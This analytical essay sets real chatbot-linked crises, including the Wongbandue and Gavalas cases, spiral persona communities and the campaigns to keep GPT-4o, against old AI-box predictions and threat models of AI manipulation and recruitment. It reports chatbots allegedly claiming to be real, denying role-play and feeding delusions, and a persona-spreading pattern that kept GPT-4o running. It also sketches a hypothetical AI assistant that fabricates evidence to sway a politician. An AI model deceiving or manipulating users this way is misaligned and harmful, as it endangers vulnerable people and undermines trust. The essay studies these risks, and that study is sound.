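Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, had struggled to think clearly since a stroke. In March 2025 he packed a suitcase to visit "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona on Facebook Messenger. According to a Reuters report that August, the chatbot had flirted with him, assured him it was real, invited him over and given him an address in New York. His wife tried to talk him out of going. He fell while hurrying to catch a train in the dark, and died of his injuries three days later.

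The chatbot could not meet him and had nothing to gain from the trip. Meta would not comment to Reuters on his death. The whole exchange was only about a thousand words, much shorter than in most of the other cases. His family knew about the stroke and the confusion that followed it, so his vulnerability is unusually clear. But the woman he set out to see did not exist, so he would not have thought of the visit without the chatbot.

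### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Floridian who worked in his father's debt-relief business, died by suicide on October 2, 2025. His father sued Google the following March. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, also represents Adam Raine's parents.

The Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* reports allegations that Gavalas began using Gemini in August for video games, shopping and travel. On August 12 he tried its voice feature and told Gemini it was "way too real". Within days he was paying $250 a month for Google's best model. The lawsuit also alleges that Gemini then took on a persona he hadn't asked for, called him its husband, and told him that federal agents were watching him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset.

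The lawsuit alleges that in late September, Gemini sent him to a storage centre near Miami's airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot that would serve as Gemini's body, and to stage a "catastrophic accident" that left no evidence. O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*, reports that he went there in tactical gear, armed with knives. No truck came, and a second trip on October 1 also failed. The lawsuit alleges that the next day Gemini told him he could leave his body and join it, and that it kept encouraging him after he wrote that he was terrified.

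Gemini had allegedly convinced him he had been chosen to "free" it from digital captivity, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*. This closely matches the AI-box story, except that Gemini was not confined. It was already available on any phone, and neither the robot nor the truck seems to have existed, so the mission could not have gained it anything. The mission could still have killed people, because the storage centre and the companies in the story were real. Gemini was more likely continuing a plot familiar from science fiction than trying to escape.

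Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* offers sympathy to the family and says that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm. It adds that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline "many times". A Google representative told the Miami Herald that the conversation was fantasy role-playing. According to the lawsuit, Gavalas had asked Gemini whether they were role-playing, and Gemini denied it. In Gizmodo's account of the complaint, Gemini called his question a "dissociation response" and urged him to get past it.

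It is hard to tell whether Gavalas or Gemini was leading. *'My Love, My King'*, by Stephen N R, cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of more than 4,700 messages. NDTV reports that Gemini tried to intervene at least 12 times, that Gavalas repeatedly steered the conversation back into the fiction, and that the two exchanged over 1,000 messages in one day. If these counts cover the same log, Gemini may have intervened only about once in every 400 messages. Gavalas evidently helped keep the story going. But if the quotations in the lawsuit are fair, Gemini supplied the missions and told him they were real. A person can enjoy a fiction without agreeing to be deceived into believing it is real.

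What he believed beforehand is also unclear. Edelson says that Gavalas had no history of mental illness, but he was getting divorced, faced a domestic violence charge and had stopped paying his mortgage. The court may never examine any of this, because Google wants the case dismissed. Google argues that words exchanged with a general-purpose AI can't be the basis for such a claim and that the First Amendment protects them, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026). The plaintiffs answer that Gemini's output isn't speech, according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026).

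### The spiral communities

Most of the people Adele Lopez describes in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* were not psychotic, and few seem to have done anything dangerous. They posted manifestos on Reddit for the "awakened" personas in their chatbots, and some eventually let the chatbot write nearly everything they posted. They founded forums, campaigned for AI rights, and shared seed prompts that awaken such personas. They also shared "spores", files that preserve a particular persona so that someone can revive it later or on another company's model. Some copied and pasted messages between two chatbots. In one exchange the chatbots switched to base64, an encoding that few people can read unaided, so the users may not have known what they were passing on.

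TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), which draws on a report by The Verge, gives Lopez's estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025 and calls the number uncertain. It also says about 30% of the personas tracked by CivAI, an organisation that studies the phenomenon, later organised some kind of project. The CivAI figure doesn't seem to be independent confirmation, because CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes its Reddit search in almost the same words as Lopez's essay.

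Users mostly lost time. Lopez noticed that their earlier interests disappeared from their accounts, and that they kept posting after other forums had removed their messages. Lopez considers many cases benign but thinks the majority did some harm, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs. Users most often recovered when a chatbot told them a lie that was too obvious.

Unlike LaMDA or Gemini, these personas benefited, at least in the sense that a virus benefits when a sneeze spreads it. People copied them, moved them to new models and published their writings partly hoping that companies would train future models on those writings. Lopez thinks the most likely explanation is that personas become more common when they prompt people to spread them, without anyone planning it.

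A critic objected that the essay includes too little about what the users believed. The critic argued that someone who thinks a new kind of mind is suffering and needs help will naturally post on its behalf, and compared Lopez's approach to explaining Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez answered that the users acted partly out of altruism and partly out of an inflated sense of importance that the chatbot had encouraged. The two accounts are compatible, because the users may have had generous motives and the personas that appealed to those motives may have spread furthest.

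*Persona Parasitology* asks what the comparison with parasites actually predicts. One prediction concerns how well personas spread from one user to the next. Suppose that 200 people read a seed prompt, 1% of them try it, half of those attempts work (as about half did for Lopez), and 30% of the resulting personas lead to another seed post. Each seed would then produce

200 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3

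new ones. Apart from the 50% and perhaps the 30%, these numbers are invented, but any result below 1 means that the chain dies out unless new personas keep appearing by themselves. The Verge's finding that posts fell sharply after GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026 suggests that this was roughly the situation. GPT-4o started most cases, and sharing alone wasn't enough to replace them. The personas haven't vanished, however. About half of the accounts that Lopez originally recorded were still active and devoted to the subject.

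### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Users protested, and some described the loss as the death of a friend or lover. Within days, the company brought the model back for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o again in February 2026, despite another campaign to keep it. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were choosing the model each day by then.

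Most campaigners spent little more than time and a subscription fee. GPT-4o stayed available for about six more months, the clearest benefit any AI system got from its users in these cases. Lopez first thought the model had been lucky but later became less sure, and added that future models would know the tactic works.

But users hardly needed persuading to defend something they liked. When Coca-Cola replaced its recipe in 1985, angry customers protested, and the company restored the old one within three months. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o, unlike a soft drink, could tell users it loved them and help them write their letters. To show that GPT-4o had influenced the campaign, researchers would need chats in which it asked users to save it before they had thought of doing so.

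### How the predictions did

| | The AI-box prediction | The cases |
|---|---|---|
| The persuader | A superhuman AI, with a human standing in for it | Ordinary chatbots, from 2022 onwards |
| The listener | Someone determined to refuse one known request | People who had made no such resolution |
| Time needed | About two hours | Usually days to months, but a thousand words for Wongbandue |
| How it worked | Unknown, but presumably very clever argument | Affection, praise and a shared story |
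| What the AI got | Its freedom | Usually nothing |

Yudkowsky was right that words alone can lead a person to do something drastic, and he said so when most people found the idea absurd. If anything, he and Bostrom overestimated how capable the AI would have to be. LaMDA was crude by today's standards, and the persona that invited Wongbandue to New York needed no plan and little intelligence.

The strange outcomes Altman forecast came before anyone had shown that AI could persuade people at a superhuman level. The best models have since moved opinions further than elite debaters, but mainly because they can write more and faster. Altman's later worry about accidental persuasion fits what happened to Gavalas and Lemoine better than his original forecast does.

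The predictions were least accurate about how persuasion would work. People who imagined an AI talking its way out of a box expected a guarded listener to lose an argument to a brilliant opponent. But the people in these cases mostly wanted the conversation to continue, and many grew attached to the chatbot before it asked them for anything. Even Eugene Torres was already looking to ChatGPT for answers about reality when it allegedly told him to keep his contact with other people to a minimum. In the petition experiments, chatbots also got signatures mostly from people who already supported the cause.

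Several of these people began as sceptics, so "willing" needs some qualification. Lemoine's job was to find fault with LaMDA, and blaked looked down on language models. Micky Small, the writer who was soon spending ten hours a day with ChatGPT, also had doubts at first. OPB reports that she had been using it to outline screenplays during her master's degree, and that what followed lasted two months. But doubting that a chatbot is conscious is different from resolving never to do a particular thing for it. A gatekeeper knows in advance which request to refuse, while Small and blaked had no reason to expect a request at all.

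The cases are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could win the original game. A chatbot that persuades a lonely man to look for a robot might not be able to persuade a security engineer who expects the attempt, has colleagues to consult and can end the conversation. Yudkowsky's results are still the best-known evidence on that narrower question, and they come from five games between humans that outsiders can't examine.

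## What the evidence means for scenarios of AI manipulation and recruitment

Few plans for using AI to manipulate people would require it to persuade a gatekeeper who has already decided to refuse. Four threat models, or step-by-step accounts of how a harm could happen, cover most of what people worry about.

- Mass opinion: a system shifts the views of a large population, for example before an election.
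- Recruitment: an AI system with aims of its own persuades a few people to do things for it.
- A key person: a system sways one official, executive or engineer whose decision matters a great deal.
- A human operator: somebody uses a chatbot to manipulate other people, for money, politics or revenge.

All four scenarios require some version of the same five conditions. The manipulator must have access to the right people and be able to steer them in a direction it chooses. Those people must act reliably. The plan must stay secret from anyone who could stop it, and the influence must last as long as the plan takes. The table shows whether the crisis cases support each condition, count against it or don't address it.

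| Condition | Mass opinion | A few helpers | One key person | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Untouched | Support | Untouched | Partial support |
| Chosen direction | Against | Partial support | Untouched | Untouched |
| Reliable action | Untouched | Against | Against | Partial support |
| Secrecy | Untouched | Mostly against | Against | Untouched |
| Persistence | Untouched | Mixed | Against | Support |

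Eight of the 20 entries are "untouched", largely because the chatbots in the cases had no plan to carry out or hide.

### Moving many people a little

The crisis cases provide almost no evidence about whether chatbots could sway elections. A chatbot that agrees with its users makes people on both sides surer of their views, but a campaign needs them all to move in the same direction.

The persuasion experiments are more relevant, and they did move people in a chosen direction. They include contests between AI and expert humans, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, whose results Jack Clark (2026) called "definitive" in *Import AI 462*. Outside a paid study, though, a persuasive chatbot still has to find an audience. Felix Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, accepts that chatbots can change opinions but says that a future in which they swing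 elections "isn't even close". People distrust political messages, have little attention to spare and discount sources they dislike. Simon recalls that later research largely debunked similar fears about Cambridge Analytica's targeted advertising in 2016.

In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Sacha Altay reviewed the evidence from the 2024 elections and concluded that social, cultural and personal factors influence how people vote more than AI-generated content does. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues more broadly that people are good at weighing what others tell them and are more often too stubborn than too gullible.

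*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) suggests that chatbots may get past this vigilance because the qualities that make them useful don't set off the checks people apply to human speakers. This is still a hypothesis, and the experiment in which British adults read a chatbot's hidden instructions counts partly against it. Reading the instructions halved the effect, which shows that people can be vigilant towards a chatbot if they know what to look for. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, sees little superhuman in the results. On this account, models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and the new element is the number of conversations they can hold at once.

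Researchers who think AI is highly persuasive and those who doubt it disagree less than it seems. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their chatbots' effects on petition signing were comparable to those of face-to-face canvassing, and often larger, but suggested that the main obstacle may be getting people to engage at all. This would be a problem for an outside campaign but not for a company that runs a popular chatbot, because its users already come to it with questions, some of them political. Simon's doubts about reach are therefore less reassuring if a company were to slant its own chatbot's answers. It is also uncertain how well such a slant would work in different countries, since Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between Britain, the United States and India.

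### Why people in crisis make poor helpers

People cite the crisis cases most often when discussing recruitment by AI. The online post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that people with "AI psychosis" already act in the interests of AI systems, or at least of personas that spread, and that some wreck their lives for no gain. By this reasoning, a much more capable AI could support many human proxies at once and put more effort into those who made progress.

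The cases support part of the recruitment scenario. Users gave chatbots hundreds of unpaid hours. Some allegedly followed instructions that originated with the chatbot, as when Jonathan Gavalas went to a storage centre to intercept a truck. But a helper also has to carry out a task competently and keep it secret, and a person in crisis is badly suited to both.

Reboot's *Surviving AI Psychosis* is a first-person account by a technology founder who had written a master's thesis on how people become attached to AI companions. He began discussing philosophy with ChatGPT in September 2024. A few months later he was in a psychiatric ward, believing that he was protecting Donald Trump from a robotic cat. He thought the cat was Roko's Basilisk, a vengeful future AI from an internet thought experiment. He was devoted to this mission, but his devotion would have been of no use to anyone trying to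 recruit him for a plan of their own.

Some people contacted authorities or the press, which a conspirator would want to avoid. Allan Brooks wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police, and Blake Lemoine went to a newspaper and lost the job that gave him access to LaMDA. The Futurism reporting quoted in Slashdot's *People Are Being Committed After Spiraling Into 'ChatGPT Psychosis'* describes broken marriages, lost jobs and homelessness. One man told his wife he needed to go to hospital after what Futurism called a ten-day descent. People in these crises tended to lose the money, access or credibility they could have offered a conspirator.

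The record is biased on this point, however, because it would not include a person who calmly did a few favours for a chatbot and told nobody. The people who posted manifestos for "awakened" personas come closer to this description, since most were not psychotic and many kept it up for months, but their tasks were easy and public. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagined a likeable AI bringing together several talented people who would never otherwise have cooperated. The same commenter had noticed that young security experts and engineers, who would be the most useful recruits, seemed unusually resistant to becoming attached to AI. That is only an impression, but researchers could test it.

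Unreliable helpers are a serious obstacle to a coordinated plot but a minor one to a scheme that can absorb many failures. Suppose each helper has a 50% chance of doing the task properly and, independently, a 70% chance of keeping quiet, so that 35% do both. A plan that needs all three of its helpers to do both would work 0.35³, or about 4%, of the time. If any one of the three is enough, and the other two can fail without giving the plan away, it would work 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%, of the time. These numbers are invented, but the difference is general. However, a scheme that can absorb failures still needs them to be harmless, and Brooks's emails suggest that they often wouldn't be.

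### Swaying one person in a key position

An AI that wanted to influence a minister would gain little by making the minister delusional. The online post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI assistant wants her to distrust a longtime adviser. She takes the assistant's advice seriously because she once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Over a month, the assistant tells her that the adviser is undermining her, and it supports the claim with a think-tank report it fabricated. When she asks for counterarguments, it shows her the weakest ones it can find.

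The post answers three objections. The first is that governments will be slow to adopt AI. The post replies that they already have, citing the Pentagon's announcement in January 2026 that Grok would join Google's AI on its network. The second is that people resist beliefs they have no incentive to hold, and the post replies that relying on a very competent adviser is itself a strong incentive. The third is that the truth will prevail. The post argues that it may not, because people often keep false beliefs despite correction and the AI would be filtering what she reads. The post acknowledges that all this assumes an AI far more capable than today's that is trying to deceive her, and nobody doing much to prevent it. It suggests defences such as setting up competing AIs to catch each other's lies.

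Very little in this story resembles a delusional spiral. The politician sleeps well, keeps her job and believes something ordinary. The crisis cases support only one step in the story, that usefulness earns trust. Several users came to see a chatbot as an authority after it had helped them with practical tasks. The experiments support another step, because chatbots in the conspiracy studies that had to stick to accurate arguments still misled people by selecting which ones to present. Brooks's experience is mixed evidence for the proposed defence of consulting a second AI. Gemini flattered him when he asked leading questions and corrected him only when he asked neutrally. If the politician lets her assistant write the question for the second AI, she may not learn much from the answer.

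The methods in these cases would also work badly on someone in an important job, because weeks of ten-hour conversations and lost sleep are hard to hide from close staff. *Manipulating minds*, a study by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer for the think tank RAND, examines the security implications of AI-induced psychosis. RAND found 49 documented cases, according to Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*. According to HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security*, the study concludes that near-term effects are probably limited and unlikely to reach key security roles, and that the greater concern is targeted manipulation, or future advanced AI influencing high-risk people or groups. That seems right, though 49 cases, most of them involving earlier mental health conditions, are weak evidence of how officials would fare.

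### A person behind the chatbot

The remaining scenario is the least exotic because a human operator sets the aims. The crisis cases mostly lack that direction, but they are good evidence that a chatbot can hold someone's attention for a long time at almost no cost. It may not need long. After exchanging only about a thousand words with a chatbot, Thongbue Wongbandue set out to meet a woman who didn't exist. A swindler would also need much less from a victim than an AI would need from a helper. One bank transfer is enough, and it hardly matters if the victim tells everybody the next day.

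Some entries in the table would change if the operator only wanted to harm the target. Erratic behaviour, a public scene and a lost job make someone less useful as a helper, but they are the outcome an operator would want if the aim were to remove a rival. RAND's researchers seriously considered whether someone could use chatbots to induce psychosis deliberately. No known case shows that anyone can do this to a chosen target. The chatbots affected a few people out of hundreds of millions, and nobody selected those people in advance.

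An operator also has to get the target to talk to a chatbot that will follow hostile instructions. This may be easier for an abusive partner or a guru, who already has the target's trust, than for a stranger.

### Early warning or faulty product

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat the cases as an early warning, though not mainly about persuasion. The online supplement to their book If Anyone Builds It imagines a man called John who agrees that flattering people on the edge of psychosis is harmful, and then does it to his own friends. They argue that we would not give John more power, even if his friends were likely to break down anyway, and that chatbots are like him. Chatbots can explain why feeding a delusion is wrong and still feed it, so what they can say about right and wrong is a poor guide to what they will do.

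Others, including Jutla, Jared Moore and the families suing OpenAI, see the chatbot as a consumer product with a dangerous fault. If they are right, the remedy is better design and legal liability, and the cases provide little evidence about future AI. Yudkowsky shares part of this view. In a New York Times interview quoted by Longreads (2025), he said that to a corporation, a person slowly going insane "looks like an additional monthly user".

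Several newer models behaved better in the replayed conversations, but this improvement does not show whether developers have removed the cause of the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted in August 2025 that companies would find ways to reduce it. They expect such fixes to suppress the symptom and leave the cause, which they think is that training gives a model drives its developers did not intend.

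A better test is whether the behaviour comes back under unusual conditions. GPT-5.4 became less safe in long conversations, which is some evidence that it does. This could point to a deeper problem, or models may simply get worse at following their training as conversations grow. Either way, the cases are weak evidence that any chatbot had a drive of its own, which the recruitment scenario requires.

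### How companies and regulators treat the risk

OpenAI's original framework for severe risks tracked persuasion. Its top level, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The crisis cases fall far short of that level because they involve a small minority of users. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) dropped the category. It tracked only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, and it defined "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet these criteria, without specifying which ones it failed, and that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. It planned to rely on its rules against political manipulation and on investigating misuse.

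Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a social and regulatory issue, or leaving it to its usage rules. Zvi was blunter in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, calling the removal of persuasion the one big change he was "definitely not okay with". The revised framework still covers part of the recruitment scenario. It lists long-range autonomy as a research area and defines it to include successful social engineering, or tricking people into giving access or help, where an attack needs it.

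In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction and introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold and marks it "exploratory". A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and so add to expected harm on a severe scale. The word "systematically" would exclude most of what happened in the crisis cases.

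The framework recommends against costly security measures for such models, on the grounds that the harm would unfold slowly and society could defend itself. This reasoning suits mass opinion, where journalists and rival campaigns can answer a false claim, better than private conversations, where friends and relatives can't rebut claims they haven't seen. The framework also classes manipulation as misuse, which fits a human operator better than an AI pursuing its own aims. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the latest version as an improvement but criticises it for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

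The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that in experiments, AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing. It also concluded that people had used AI for manipulation in the real world, though not yet widely.

European law has since led OpenAI to address manipulation again. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans techniques that work subliminally or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues, who also count the attempt to manipulate as a harm, note that the Act and its voluntary Code of Practice define harmful manipulation mainly by its results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Code and a Californian law, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, biological and other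 weapons, and loss of control. It sets capability levels for the other three but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

Monitoring makes sense for influence campaigns, which leave a pattern across many accounts. But it would have been a poor substitute for testing in April 2025, when millions of people had the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before OpenAI noticed the problem. The new document's examples of severe harm include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage "arising from a single incident". Deaths that follow separate conversations, months apart and in different cities, might never count as a single incident, however many there are.
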